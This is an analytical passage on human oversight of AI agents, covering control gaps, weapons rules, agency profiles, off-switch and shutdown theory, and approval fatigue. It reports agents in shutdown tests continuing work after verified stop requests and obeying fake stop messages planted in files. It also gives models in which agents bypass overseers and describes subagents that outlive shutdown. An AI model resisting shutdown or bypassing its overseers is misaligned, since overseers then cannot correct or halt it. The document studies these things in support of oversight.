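Philosophers usually want meaningful human control because they hope it will prevent *responsibility gaps*, in which a machine does harm that seems to deserve blame but no human can be blamed. Hindriks and Veluwenkamp (2023) deny in *The risks of autonomous machines* that such gaps exist and argue that the real problem is a *control gap*. Veluwenkamp and Hindriks (2024) define a control gap in *Artificial agents* as a shortfall between the causal control an agent has and the moral control it should have or imitate, where an agent can be a person, an organisation or a machine.

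One argument holds that responsibility gaps, cases where blame is fitting but there is nobody to blame, are contradictory. If blame is fitting, there is a reason to blame someone. Nobody can have a reason to do the impossible, so there must be someone to blame. On this view, people believe in such gaps because they overlook that some accidents are nobody's fault, and that in others the blame belongs to someone who acted earlier, such as a negligent engineer.

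The argument depends on what "fitting" means. A bereaved family might, without contradiction, feel that a death calls for someone to blame and accept that there is no such person. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci's *Four Responsibility Gaps with Artificial Intelligence* (2021) also rejects attempts to dismiss the gaps as a false problem. It argues that different features of AI can undermine different forms of responsibility, of which blame is only one.

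Whoever is right about blame, control gaps are the more useful idea for overseers because they exist before anyone is harmed. A drunk driver who gets home without an accident still had a control gap throughout the drive. A benefits tool that ignores doctors' letters has one on its first day, even if no applicant is ill that week.

Veluwenkamp and Hindriks hold that the people who design, manage and regulate a machine have a duty to close its control gaps, and describe four ways to do it. Those people could turn the machine into a moral agent, though Veluwenkamp and Hindriks mostly assume that machines are not. They could give operators meaningful human control, so that people and machine together respond to moral reasons. They could also add safety barriers, such as a hard limit on what the machine can do, or restrict where and when anyone may use it. Barriers and restrictions add no control,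 but they lower the risk, so less control is needed. For instance, if the benefits agency stopped its tool from refusing anyone, the official would have far fewer errors to catch.

Mirzaeighazi and Stenseke object that this view would approve any machine that makes fewer mistakes than people do. Veluwenkamp and Hindriks reply that the acceptable level of risk may well be lower for machines than for humans. They do not say how much lower, so a regulator would face the same difficulty as under the AI Act, which sets no acceptable level of remaining risk.

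### "Judgment" and "control" in the rules on weapons

The US Defense Department has avoided the word "control". Its directive on autonomy in weapons, issued in 2012 and revised in 2023, requires systems to be designed so that commanders and operators can exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven quote an analyst who prefers "control" because they consider "judgment" more passive.

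Whether a rule requires "judgement" or "control" could affect which weapons are acceptable. Suppose a commander thinks carefully before launching a weapon that will then search for targets for six hours. The commander has exercised judgement, and a government could argue that the level was appropriate. The tracking condition also applies during those six hours, so the weapon would have to not fire if a school bus stopped beside the target.

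Meaningful human control does not necessarily require a person to approve each attack. Some critics of autonomous weapons, such as Peter Asaro, think it does. Roorda thinks it can be enough for commanders to follow NATO's existing targeting procedures, because they would then use the weapon only where it will behave as they intend. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven agree with Roorda that control can work at a distance, but doubt that following a procedure ensures that commanders understand the weapon. They cite Dan Saxon, a former war crimes prosecutor, on what a general would have to assess before using such a weapon, including its accuracy, whether it can obey the laws of war in that particular place, whether staff could deactivate it immediately, and whether the enemy could take it over. They conclude that the robots of 2018 would not be under meaningful human control if they could start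 attacks unsupervised on an unpredictable battlefield, but that future weapons might be.

*Lethal autonomous weapon systems (LAWS)* (2025) instead bases its rule on the human's position. It recommends banning weapons with no human in or on the loop, and allowing some with a human on the loop under strict conditions. This rule is easier to write into a treaty, but how much control it secures depends largely on the conditions, since a person watching forty drones may be on the loop without having time to stop any of them.

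No treaty yet settles what it means for a person to control a machine. In November 2026, states party to the UN's Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons met in Geneva, where Secretary-General António Guterres urged them to move towards a binding instrument with "clear prohibitions and restrictions" (Deen, 2026, *UN's Attempt to Regulate Killer Robots Hits a Dead End*). Nearly 100 countries supported negotiations on binding rules. On 21 November, the 128 participating states agreed only to start drafting an instrument over the next two years (The Brussels Times, 2026, *UN reaches agreement at conference on 'killer robots'*).

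The agreement leaves open whether the instrument will be legally binding. CNA's *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026) attributes this to opposition from large arms producers such as the United States and Russia, while Stanciuc's *‘You cannot hold a machine accountable’* (2026) mentions only Russia as blocking formal negotiations. Until at least 2028, then, states can keep endorsing human control while meaning different things by it.

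### What a regulator could check

Cavalcante Siebert, Lupetti and colleagues (2022) tried to turn tracking and tracing into four properties that designers can work towards. The table shows how these apply to the benefits tool.

| Property | What a regulator could check | What would remain uncertain |
|---|---|---|
| The system has an explicitly defined range of morally significant situations in which it should operate | Whether the range is written down, and whether the tool hands over files that fall outside it | Whether the range is the right one |
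| People and AI have compatible representations of the task and of each other | Whether officials can predict what the tool will do with sample files | Whether they could do so in unfamiliar cases |
| A person's responsibility matches their ability and authority to control the system | Caseloads, access rights, and what happens after an override | Whether officials would dare to use their authority |
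| Clear links connect the AI's actions to people who are aware of their moral responsibility | Logs, named people, and interviews about the tool's limits | Whether those people really see themselves as responsible |

Much of this resembles the checklists that regulators could already use for oversight. Tracking adds a test, which is to change a rule and see what the tool does. Suppose the agency decides that caring for a sick child excuses a missed interview. A regulator could take 100 old files in which the new rule should turn a refusal into a grant, and 100 in which it should make no difference, then run them all through the tool again. If the tool changed its recommendation in 92 of the first group and 3 of the second, it would be tracking the new rule fairly well. If it changed 10 in each group, it would hardly be tracking the rule.

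Such a test covers only the rules and files someone thought to include. For example, the wolf classifier would have passed a test in which every wolf stood in snow and no husky did.

Some distal reasons are easier to inspect once engineers have turned them into settings. A white paper from the Norwegian research institute SINTEF gives the example of a vehicle set to drive more carefully by capping its speed and keeping it further from other traffic. An inspector can measure the speed and the distance. But the settings are only proxies for the reason, and a car could stay within them and still be dangerous on ice. Researchers are still working out how to apply the theory in a working vehicle, which is the subject of Suryana's (2026) doctoral dissertation at Delft, *Operationalising Meaningful Human Control for Reason-Responsive Decision-Making in Automated Vehicles*.

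Testing the tool cannot establish which reasons it ought to track. If a ministry ordered the agency to refuse more claims and refusals rose, a regulator could confirm that the tool had responded to the order. But a court or parliament would have to decide whether the order was a good reason to refuse anyone.

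## What kind of agent is being overseen, and why does it matter?

Officials who are ordered to refuse more claims can ask why, object or resign, whereas the benefits tool can only apply a new threshold. An AI agent falls somewhere between them, because it can plan steps that nobody specified and discuss its instructions in ordinary language, but has no job to lose. Its position between the two affects how far an overseer can use methods for managing people, and whether a stop button will work.

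### What philosophers mean by an agent

Many philosophers reserve the word "agent" for beings that act for reasons. In the tradition of Donald Davidson, acting for a reason involves beliefs and desires, as when a person reaches for a cup because they want coffee and believe the cup contains some. On this view, a being without beliefs and desires may move but does not act. Harry Frankfurt drew attention to a further ability, reflecting on one's own desires. Unlike a dog, which eats when it is hungry, a person can ask why they eat under stress and decide to stop. Other philosophers think requiring intentions is too strict, since people also jump up to dance without having planned to.

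Computer scientists require much less of an agent. In their standard textbook, Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig count as an agent anything one can view as sensing its environment and acting on it, which would include a thermostat. In *Comparative Perspectives on Agency*, Facal (2026) reports on a symposium about this mismatch and sees a real tension between the two uses of the term.

Daniel Dennett's view lies in between. On his account, a system has a goal if attributing the goal to it helps people predict or understand what it does. Saying that a chess program is trying to capture the queen helps people predict its moves, but saying that a calculator wants the right answer doesn't help them predict its output. *Agents and Devices* (2018) turns this idea into a comparison between describing a system as a goal-seeker and describing it as a simple device. A system that runs in circles may look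 like a poor goal-seeker, but the rule "when there is a wall in front, turn right" describes it well.

The benefits tool is easy to describe as a device that recommends an investigation if declared income differs from the tax record. Suppose the agency also installs an *office agent*, which staff can ask to do almost any desk work. When told to complete a claim, it emails the applicant for a missing payslip, searches a database when no reply comes, and then writes to the employer. We can predict those steps from the goal of getting the payslip, but not from any short rule.

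### Agency in several dimensions

Dung (2025), in *Understanding Artificial Agency*, argues that a yes-or-no verdict hides most of what matters, and describes agency along five dimensions:

- *Goal-directedness* is the tendency to seek or maintain certain states across many situations. Even bacteria have it in a minimal form.
- *Autonomy* is the ability to function without someone else's intervention. It is higher in systems that rely more on learning than on built-in knowledge.
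- *Efficacy* is the ability to affect the world without another being's help.
- *Planning* is the ability to make decisions that depend on one another over time.
- *Intentionality* is the ability to act for reasons. In Dung's proposal, a system has it if it has beliefs and can reflect on its reasons, then endorse or revise them.

None of the five dimensions of agency requires consciousness. A system with no goals is not an agent, but the other four dimensions can vary independently. One system is more of an agent than another, without qualification, only if it scores at least as high on every dimension and higher on at least one. Often, when two systems are compared, neither meets this condition.

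Dung also distinguishes *habitual control*, in which a system has learned which actions tend to be rewarded, from *goal-directed control*, in which it represents the outcomes of its actions and their value, and uses these to choose. Psychologists test for the difference in animals by making a reward worthless and seeing whether the animal still works for it. An overseer could try something similar. If the agency stops requiring payslips and the office agent keeps asking for them, changing the stated goal was not enough to change its behaviour.

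### Profiling the tool and the office agent

Kasirzadeh and Gabriel (2025), in *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance*, offer a scheme designed for regulators. They drop intentionality because their account does not require human-like mental states, and they rate a system from 0 to 5 on autonomy, efficacy, goal complexity and generality. Efficacy depends on both how much a system can affect its environment and whether it acts in a simulation, through human intermediaries, or directly on the physical world.

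They rate a Waymo self-driving car at 4 for autonomy, efficacy and goal complexity, but only 2 for generality, because it only drives. The language model Claude 3.5 Sonnet, with access to software tools, scored 4 for goal complexity and 3 for the other three, so neither agent is more advanced on every dimension. The table applies their levels to the benefits agency.

| Dimension | Benefits tool | Office agent |
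|---|---|---|
| Autonomy | 1: automates one task, and people do the rest | 4: works alone under set conditions |
| Efficacy | 2: has a small effect, through an official | 3 or 4: changes records and payments itself |
| Goal complexity | 1: pursues one goal directly | 4: balances and orders many subgoals |
| Generality | 1: does one task | 3: does several kinds of work |

The office agent's efficacy is hard to rate because a payments database is neither a simulation nor a physical object, and the agent makes payments without a human intermediary. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel present their efficacy levels as initial guidance, and two assessors could easily disagree about such a case. The scheme is still useful because each dimension creates a different problem for the overseer.

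For *autonomy*, Kasirzadeh and Gabriel suggest that periodic review may be enough at level 1, while level 4 may need continuous monitoring and a way to override the system. But continuous monitoring is hardest at level 4. An official with enough time can read every refusal the tool recommends, but following the hundreds of small steps the agent takes on every claim would eliminate the savings that justified using it.

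*Efficacy* determines how much damage the agent can do before anyone notices. An official can reject a wrong recommendation before it takes effect, but a wrongly suspended payment may already have left someone unable to pay rent. The agency can easily reduce this risk by withdrawing the agent's permission to suspend payments, which requires no extra vigilance.

*Goal complexity* affects whether an overseer can recognise success. The official can check a recommendation to refuse against the applicant's file. But if a manager tells the office agent to clear the backlog by Friday while treating applicants considerately, there is no single right answer to check its work against. The agent could clear the backlog by closing every incomplete file, but that might not be considerate to applicants. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel expect systems with such complex goals to need layered methods of evaluation,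 or tools that make their internal reasoning easier to analyse.

*Generality* multiplies the testing an official needs. The strictest test required 59 planted errors per kind of error. If the office agent did 40 kinds of task and the agency planted one kind of error in each, testing one official would take 2,360 planted errors. At ten minutes each, that is about 66 working days. Someone could also give the agent a new kind of task at any time, which would require another 59.

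A profile describes a system in a particular setting, and Kasirzadeh and Gabriel stress that the same underlying model can have many profiles. A model that only answers questions in a chat window needs different oversight once it can write to the payments database, even if its developer has changed nothing. The agency therefore has to redo the profile whenever it gives the agent a new tool or permission.

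### Managing a clerk and managing an AI agent

Organisations have long delegated work to agents they cannot watch all the time. In *Governing AI Agents*, Kolt (2025) draws on what economics and the common law of agency say about such delegation. Economists study *principal-agent problems*, which arise because an agent usually knows more about the work than the principal who assigned it and may want something different. The common law of agency sets out the duties that agents owe the people they act for.

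The office agent is not an agent in this legal sense. Under the leading American summary of the law, an agent must be a person, an organisation, a government or another entity that can hold rights and obligations. Kolt draws questions and possible rules from the law but does not suggest that it already binds AI systems.

One of those questions concerns authority. Kolt gives the example of a user who tells an AI agent to turn $100,000 into $1 million on a retail website within a few months. The instruction leaves open which products the agent may sell, to whom and by what means. A human agent must work out what the principal would reasonably want, sometimes by asking. AI agents must also interpret incomplete instructions, and Kolt warns that they may achieve easily measured goals, such as profit, at the expense of things that are hard to measure, such as honest dealing.

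Loyalty is another concern. Human agents usually betray a principal out of self-interest. In early 2025, Kolt found only limited, though growing, evidence that AI agents have any self-interest. They can still fail their users, though. An agent might, for example, give its developer confidential information to use in training new models. A benefits agency should want to know whether its supplier's agent does this, even if the agent never makes a mistake on a claim.

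Incentives are less effective on AI agents than on human employees. A clerk works for pay and fears dismissal, but a bonus means nothing to a system that does not value money. Designers could make the system care about its own resources, but Kolt cites the philosopher Matthew Oliver's objection that this would create the conflicts of interest that agency law tries to solve. Developers do train some agents with numerical rewards. However, those rewards shape the agent before deployment, so a manager who is unhappy with its work cannot offer it a better reward to improve. Kolt adds that AI agents often fail because they cannot do an unfamiliar task, which no incentive would fix.

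Baum and colleagues identify two further losses. A new clerk learns unwritten rules through training and from colleagues, such as never calling the old number of an applicant who has fled a violent partner. A manager can also ask the clerk, "Do you see why this matters?", and correct a misunderstanding. An AI agent has not learned the job in this way, and a conversation may not change how it behaves afterwards.

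The second loss needs some qualification, because a modern agent will answer the manager's question, probably well. But its answer is weaker evidence than the clerk's would be. Kolt cites research showing that language models' stated reasoning does not always reflect how they reached an answer. The manager would learn more by giving the agent twenty invented files that test the rule. An AI agent is easier to manage in this respect, because the agency can run the same files again after every change, whereas a clerk would remember them.

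| Tool of delegation | With a new clerk | With an office agent |
|---|---|---|
| Limits on authority | The clerk knows the limits but can break them | Carries over well, because software can block an action outright |
| Reports and records | The clerk reports what seems important | Carries over, but full logs may be too long to read |
| Bonuses and penalties | The clerk cares about both | Does not carry over |
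| Shared training | The clerk picks up unwritten rules | Carries over poorly, so someone has to write the rules down |
| Checking understanding in conversation | A sensible answer is fair evidence | Carries over poorly without test cases |

### One agent or forty?

It is much less clear how many AI agents work in an office than how many clerks do. Suppose an agency runs 40 copies of the same model at once, each with its own instructions and memory, and each copy starts three helpers to search databases. The agency could count one agent (the model), 40 (the copies) or 160 (the copies and their helpers).

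Writers on agency have said more about what makes something an agent than about where one AI agent ends and another begins. Law and philosophy have dealt with a similar question about organisations. The law treats a company as a single person when it signs a contract, although many people act for it, and philosophers of group agency ask when a collective such as a board acts as one agent. The most useful way to count AI agents depends on what the overseer needs to do.

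The *model* is often the right unit for correcting a fault. If one copy misreads foreign payslips, the other 39 probably do too, and correcting them one at a time would waste the overseer's effort. Having one copy check another's work is also a poor substitute for using two separate reviewers, because the copies may share every blind spot.

To stop an action in progress, an official must stop the running copy of the system and everything it has started. Kolt notes that AutoGPT, an early AI agent, could already create further agents to help with its tasks. An official who stops only the original copy may leave its helpers sending letters. *Human Control* (2023), a formal treatment of shutdown, therefore counts a system as shut down only when any subagents have shut down too. Under agency law, human agents may usually appoint subagents only if they reasonably believe the principal consents,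 or in an emergency when they cannot reach the principal. An agency could apply the same rule to its software and keep a list of every helper and the copy that started it.

Some harms are visible only when the overseer looks at the copies as a group. If each of the 40 copies sends the same applicant one polite reminder, the applicant receives 40, but an official reading any single copy's log would see one reasonable message and no reason to stop it.

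### Why an agent might leave its off switch alone

The AI Act's stop-button duty assumes that pressing the button stops the system. For many systems this is true whatever goals we attribute to them. In *The shutdown problem*, Thornley (2024) gives the example of MuZero, a game-playing program that does not know anyone could shut it down and could not prevent it. He contrasts it with an imagined agent that does know, pursues a goal and can interfere with the button. Whether that agent shuts down depends partly on its goals, or at least on the goals it acts as if it has. As Stuart Russell puts it, "you can't fetch the coffee if you're dead", so almost any goal gives the agent some reason to keep running.

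In *The Off-Switch Game*, Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016) asked when such an agent would leave its off switch alone. In their model, a robot tries to do what is best for a human but is not sure what that is. It can act at once without consulting the human, switch itself off, or propose the action and wait for the human to either allow it or switch the robot off.

An invented example shows how the result works. The office agent is considering whether to suspend a payment that looks fraudulent. It thinks there is an 80% chance that this would be right, which is worth +10, and a 20% chance that it would leave an eligible person without money, which is worth −20. Switching itself off is worth 0. Acting at once is worth

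$$0.8 \times 10 - 0.2 \times 20 = 4.$$

A perfect official would allow the good suspensions and stop the bad ones, so waiting is worth $0.8 \times 10 = 8$. The agent does better by leaving the official in control of the switch, because it can learn from the official's decision. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove more generally that, when the human is perfectly rational, the robot never gains by bypassing the switch and strictly prefers to wait if it thinks the action could turn out either good or bad.

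Real officials make mistakes. If the official decides wrongly with probability $e$, in either direction, waiting is worth

$$0.8(1-e) \times 10 - 0.2e \times 20 = 8 - 12e.$$

This is better than acting at once only if $8 - 12e > 4$, so $e$ must be below one third. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car taking a toddler to nursery alone. The car is fairly sure what it should do and the toddler is a poor judge, so it would be irresponsible to show the child an off switch.

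The result is less comforting when the agent is usually right, because a more accurate agent has more reason to bypass an official whose judgement has not improved. The rushed official from the signal-detection example stops 60% of bad outputs but also 10% of good ones. With the figures above, waiting for this official is worth 5.6, so the agent still defers. If the agent is instead 95% sure that the suspension is right, acting at once is worth 8.5 and waiting only 8.15, so it no longer defers.

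If the agent's confidence is justified, bypassing the official is better for everyone, at least by the model's measure. The danger is an agent that is 95% sure but right only 80% of the time. It would bypass the official and achieve 4, when waiting would have achieved 5.6. *The Veto Variable* (2026) therefore makes the result depend on two conditions, neither of which an overseer can confirm from the presence of a button: the agent's uncertainty is well calibrated, and the agent treats the human's interventions as sufficiently rational evidence about its goal.

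*The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (2024) shows that an AI system can have reason to avoid shutdown even when the human overseeing it is rational and shares its goals, if the two have different information. The office agent may have seen bank records that the official has not. If it expects the official to stop a justified suspension for lack of that evidence, it has less reason to wait for the official's decision. The paper also finds that measures one would expect to help, such as sharing more information, can sometimes make the problem worse.

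The model also describes an ideal agent that tries to maximise what a human values. It shows that an agent with a fixed goal and no doubts gains little from an overseer. Developers did not build today's language-model agents to calculate this way, so the result is more useful for guiding design than for predicting their behaviour.

### The shutdown problem

Thornley starts from less friendly assumptions. His *shutdown problem* is to design an agent that shuts down when someone presses the button, does not try to prevent or cause the pressing, and otherwise pursues its goals competently. He proves three theorems about agents whose preferences meet some innocent-looking conditions. Roughly, they are as follows:

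1. An agent that prefers the button to stay unpressed will try to prevent the pressing, and an agent that prefers it pressed will try to cause it.
2. An agent that discriminates finely enough between outcomes to be useful will often have one of these preferences.
3. An agent patient enough to be useful will pay a price now to influence the button later, and the more patient it is, the more it will pay.

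The third result is awkward for the agency, which wants an office agent that will spend today organising files so that next month's work goes faster. On Thornley's account, the same patience could lead the agent to act now to make sure that it is still running then.

Thornley later proposed solving this problem by giving the agent an unusual set of preferences. The agent would care how well it does within a given running time, but would have no preference between shorter and longer running times. It would try to do good work whether it stops at noon or at five, and would have no reason to move the stopping time.

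Thorstad (2026), in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, objects that agents with Thornley's preferences give up too much. Researchers trained such agents in small grid worlds, where the agents collect coins and can press a button to play for longer. In one world, an ordinary agent presses the button and collects both coins. An agent with Thornley's preferences sometimes presses it and sometimes settles for one coin, and would do the same if the longer game offered a thousand coins. The objection is strong for an agent that has to decide for itself how long to work. It matters less when a manager sets the hours, since the agent does not need to want more time if somebody else can grant it.

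Thorstad also doubts that the theorems describe the situation that matters. Thornley's first theorem concerns what an agent prefers before anyone has asked it to stop. A request gives the agent new evidence that continuing may do harm and, if it cares about people's wishes, a further reason to comply. Thorstad's dog would rather eat something disgusting than leave it, but drops it when told to. The dog sometimes disobeys but "will not eat me", he writes, and he accepts that AI agents will not always do what people want either. His argument is about whether they will cause a catastrophe.

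That reply works for an agent that gives people's wishes enough weight. But an overseer usually needs the button because something has gone wrong, and the problem may be that the agent gives those wishes too little weight. A button that works only with well-disposed agents is therefore least reliable in the worst cases. Still, Thorstad is right that the theorems do not show how often such cases will occur, which is a question for experiments.

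### What current agents do when someone tells them to stop

*ShutdownMod* (Biyani, Luyasu and colleagues, including Thornley, 2026) inserted stop requests into recordings of partly finished software tasks and ran 63,000 tests on seven models. The agents could check a digital signature to confirm that a request came from the authorised operator.

The agents failed to stop in 0.8% and 3.6% of tests on two sets of benchmark tasks, and in 1.4% of tests built from real developers' sessions. Rates varied widely by model. In the tests built from real sessions, four models never failed to stop, while Qwen 3.8 27B failed 6.1% of the time. About three in five of the failures in those tests came after the agent had confirmed that the request was genuine. Some agents said they continued because their work was unfinished. When one order to stop mentioned that Kimi K3's budget was nearly spent, the model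 responded, "I need to quickly apply the fix before running out of budget".

Results were much worse without the signature check. On one set of tasks, Qwen's failure rate rose from 11.7% to 47.5%, and Anthropic's Fable 5's rose from zero to 23%. Biyani and colleagues also hid fake stop requests, which the agents should have ignored, in files they had to read. Gemini 3.1 Pro stopped for 26 of 32 fakes, Fable 5 for one and Qwen for none. In general, the models most likely to obey genuine requests were also the most likely to obey fake ones. If an office agent obeyed any message telling it to stop, an applicant could stop it by typing one into a letter.

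These tests measure how agents respond to a request to stop, which they have to read and act on. An agency can also cut off the agent's access or end the program, and then the agent's preferences matter only if it can interfere. The two methods work best together. A request lets the agent finish a half-written record and hand over its open files, which helps reach the safe state the AI Act calls for. Cutting the agent off works when the request fails, but it may happen after a letter has been sent and before the matching payment is made.

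### Do regulators need the idea of agency at all?

Some scholars doubt that AI systems should be called "agents". Wong (2025) objects that writers give ethical and practical reasons for treating artificial systems as agents but simply assume that these systems can act. *Understanding Large Language Models through the Lens of Artificial Agency* would restrict the word to things that actions can be "up to", and questions whether language models qualify. In law, Deborah DeMott once compared software agents to "a typewriter, a calculator, or a fax machine". Kolt replies that such descriptions no longer fit systems that can mislead the people they work for.

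A regulator could conclude from these doubts that the law can look at what a system is for and how much damage it can do, as the AI Act largely does, and leave philosophers to decide whether it acts. We don't need a theory of action to see that wrongly stopping someone's benefits is harmful. Talk of agency might even do harm if it encouraged a benefits office to tell an applicant that "the agent" had refused the claim, as though no person had chosen to use it. Ian Ayres and Jack Balkin argue that the law can hold AI systems' conduct to objective standards, whether or not the systems have intentions.

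The sceptics are right that a legal duty should not depend on whether something is truly an agent. A supplier could argue about that for years, and settling the question would not help an official know what to watch. But the duty should not depend on purpose and risk alone either. If the benefits tool and the office agent both decide unemployment claims, they serve the same purpose and can do the same harm to an applicant. Yet a careful official with ten minutes per file might oversee the tool well and miss most of what the agent does.

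A regulator could ask for the missing facts without using the word "agent". It could ask how many steps the system can take before a person sees one, which steps cannot be undone, and whether the system can start other programs and, if so, whether they stop when it does. A supplier can answer these questions without taking a position on Davidson's or Dennett's account of agency.

Generality is the hardest property to handle when systems are classified only by their purpose. Someone can classify the benefits tool by reading its brochure, but an office agent sold for general desk work may have no high-risk purpose until a manager asks it to sort out the week's benefit claims.

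## How can a person oversee an agent that never stops acting?

Suppose the manager does ask, and the office agent starts work on the agency's 1,000 claims a day. If each claim takes 30 actions, such as opening a record, emailing an employer or changing a payment date, the agent takes 30,000 actions a day. Approving them at ten seconds each would take 83 hours. The agency bought the agent to save labour, but it would need fourteen officials, each reviewing for six hours a day, to approve the agent's actions.

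If the agency instead reviewed the totals each month, it might not discover a problem until people had already been harmed. Suppose the agent closes any claim whose applicant has not answered a letter within seven days, and post to outlying villages takes four days each way. No single closure looks wrong. By the time the monthly figures show that villagers lose their claims far more often than people in town, some have gone weeks without money.

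Baum and colleagues see this as a dilemma for *reactive oversight*, which responds to a system's actions during or after the event. Checking every action removes the autonomy that made the agent worth using, and checking patterns afterwards comes too late for harms that build up over many small steps. They propose adding anticipatory oversight, in which a person sets the agent's limits in advance and keeps revising them. How important this addition is depends partly on how bad people are at approving actions one at a time.

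### How people review an agent's actions

Most of the evidence comes from programmers. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, originally asked users for permission before it ran a command or changed a file. According to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, users accepted 93% of these requests, and the constant clicking led them to stop paying close attention. The acceptance rate alone is little evidence of inattention, because most commands are harmless.

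In a later experiment, Anthropic's researchers tested whether people notice harmful permission requests by having 1,053 paid testers work with the agent. According to a description that the programmer Simon Willison quotes, they replaced one request partway through each session with a clearly dangerous command. *Why Human Approval Often Degrades into a Rubber Stamp* (2026), a blog post about Anthropic's data, reports that only 143 testers (13.6%) blocked it. The rate was about 17% early in a session and 5% after more than 50 requests. An automated check, in which a separate AI model judges each command, blocked 89%.

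The testers worked in isolated environments, where a mistake could not damage anything of their own, so people may be more careful in their real jobs. But the stakes were just as low at the start of a session as at the end, so low stakes do not explain the drop. In August 2026, Anthropic announced in *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) that the automated check would replace approval of each action as the default on most plans.

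The check makes mistakes too. When Anthropic ran an earlier version on 52 real actions in which an agent had gone further than its user wanted, the check let 17% through. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the check identified the danger but wrongly treated the user as having consented. Someone who asks an agent to tidy up a project has not necessarily agreed to let it delete the earlier versions. A more vigilant reviewer would not solve this problem, because the reviewer also needs to know what the user would have wanted. Anthropic calls the check "not a drop-in replacement for careful human review on high-stakes infrastructure".

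People seem to engage more when they judge a whole plan. Claude Code's users rejected 39% of the multi-step plans it proposed, but only 3% of single commands, according to *Why Human Approval Often Degrades into a Rubber Stamp*. However, someone may reject a plan because they prefer another approach, without having spotted any danger. An agent can also depart from its plan, yet *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) cites research in which experienced developers treated the plan as a "faithful proxy" of what the agent would do.

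Experienced users supervise agents differently from new ones. According to Blockchain News, an earlier Anthropic study of how its customers use agents found that new users let Claude Code run without any approvals in about 20% of sessions, and that users did so in more than 40% by their 750th session. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users. Digital Watch's *AI agent autonomy rises as users gain trust in Anthropic’s Claude Code* adds that they interrupted when something seemed unusual. In Baum and Laux's terms, these users had changed from gates to switches. The figures don't show whether they interrupted at the right moments, and people who stay for 750 sessions may have been different from the start.

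Moving the review to the end of a job does not stop habit from setting in. *Habituation at the Gate* (2026) follows 400 people through 11,429 reviews of code that AI agents had written. As reviewers gained experience, their approval rate rose by 14.5 percentage points and they wrote 22% fewer comments on specific lines. Easier work does not seem to explain this, because the typical submission stayed the same size. Reviewers had not become more lenient in general either, since approvals of human-written code in the same projects fell. Some of the extra approvals may have been right, if reviewers had learned which of the agents' habits were harmless. But reviewers who had stopped looking closely would also approve more and comment less.

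Mitchell and colleagues, who work outside the Baum and Langer group, conclude that "oversight degrades the overseer". Their paper reviews existing research and reports no new experiment. They worry that an agent's user usually has to both get the work done and check how the agent does it, and that wanting to get the work done encourages quick approval. They also describe a possible feedback loop. If developers train an agent on its users' approvals, and tired users approve whatever is easy to skim, the agent may learn to write confident summaries and oversimplified plans, which would make the next review even less careful. This is plausible, but they don't measure how often it happens.

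They consider the objection that people will adapt to agents as they adapted to search engines. They answer that a user evaluates the results a search engine returns, but authorises an agent's actions while its plan is already running. Two of their many remedies would suit the benefits agency. It could limit what the agent may do without approval, so that officials can focus on the decisions that need their attention, and it could have the agent finish a coherent piece of work before an official reviews the whole. They also suggest tracking whether officials spend less time on reviews while approving as much as before, but warn that this is a form of workplace surveillance.

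### The secretary agent and Sheridan's five functions

Baum and colleagues develop their proposal using the example of an imaginary secretary agent. The head of a research group lets it manage her work correspondence. It sorts her messages, drafts routine replies, schedules meetings, declines minor requests and passes on whatever needs her attention. It handles dozens of items an hour.

Over a week, the agent declines several meetings, each for a good reason: the slot is taken, she doesn't know the person, or the topic is marginal. But students tend to ask at short notice, when collaborators and journalists have already booked the time, so these individually reasonable decisions together cut students off from their supervisor. She would object if she saw the pattern, because supervising students is part of her job. In the language of meaningful human control, her commitment to supervising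 them is a distal reason that the agent has failed to track.

To work out where she could have stepped in, Baum and colleagues turn to Thomas Sheridan, one of the engineers behind the ten-level scale of automation. Sheridan divided a supervisor's work into five functions:

- **Plan** what the system should do and how.
- **Teach** the system the plan, which for an AI agent means configuring and instructing it.
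- **Monitor** the system as it works.
- **Intervene** when something goes wrong.
- **Learn** from what happened, so that the next run goes better.

Monitoring is the supervisory function people do worst over long periods, and they can't monitor a fast agent thoroughly without slowing it to their own pace. Baum and colleagues therefore shift most of the supervisor's effort to planning and teaching before the agent starts and to learning afterwards. Good managers already work this way, but the head of a group who uses an agent as a secretary has to spell out what an experienced human secretary would know, such as that students matter.

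### A written agenda

She writes the agent a *normative agenda*, an explicit and revisable statement of the conditions on which she lets it act for her. It has four parts. *Purposes* state what the agent should achieve and which purpose takes priority if two conflict. *Authorisation boundaries* state what it may and may not do. *Considerations* are the values, commitments and institutional rules that should guide it where no specific rule decides the case. *Escalation triggers* are the conditions under which it must stop and ask.

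She can take much of this from her existing roles, since her institution has a confidentiality policy and her funder sets conditions. These roles can conflict, for example when a student needs urgent help on the day a report to the funder is due, and then she has to decide which comes first.

Most entries in the agenda are defaults with exceptions. For example, she may normally ignore unsolicited media requests, but not if the journalist is a long-standing collaborator. Baum and colleagues think nobody could list every such exception in advance, so they require only that the agenda be open to revision.

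A first version might look like this:

- **Purposes:** Keep correspondence moving and protect time for research. If they conflict, protect the research time.
- **Authorisation boundaries:** The agent may schedule, move and decline meetings. It may send unpublished manuscripts to collaborators who ask for them. It may not accept new deadlines.
- **Considerations:** Unpublished work is confidential. Earlier bookings normally take priority over later requests.
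- **Escalation triggers:** Ask about complaints, legal questions and anything from the funder.

Writing down an agenda does not make the agent follow it. Baum and colleagues describe three ways to make an agenda guide an agent's behaviour, which work best together. Developers can train the agent to respond to the reasons in the agenda. They can build limits into its decision process, for instance by separating the part that works out what is permissible from the part that pursues the goal. They can also impose external limits, such as restricted access or a monitor that alerts a person when the agent seems unsure.

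The limits around the agent are the easiest to rely on. Nannini, Smith and colleagues (2026) argue in *AI Agents Under EU Law* that telling a model not to delete files "is not a security control", because the model may ignore the instruction or someone may trick it. An agent that only summarises email should have no technical means of sending or deleting it. In the sample agenda, software can block the agent from accepting deadlines in a project system, but it can't so easily enforce the priority of research time, which depends on the agent's judgement.

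### One turn of the cycle

Anticipatory oversight is a cycle with three phases. In the *specification* phase, the head of the group writes the agenda. In the *runtime* phase, the agent acts under it. In the *inspection* phase, she compares what the agent did with what she wanted and revises the agenda. She can also test a draft in simulation, for example on last term's messages, before the agent acts under it.

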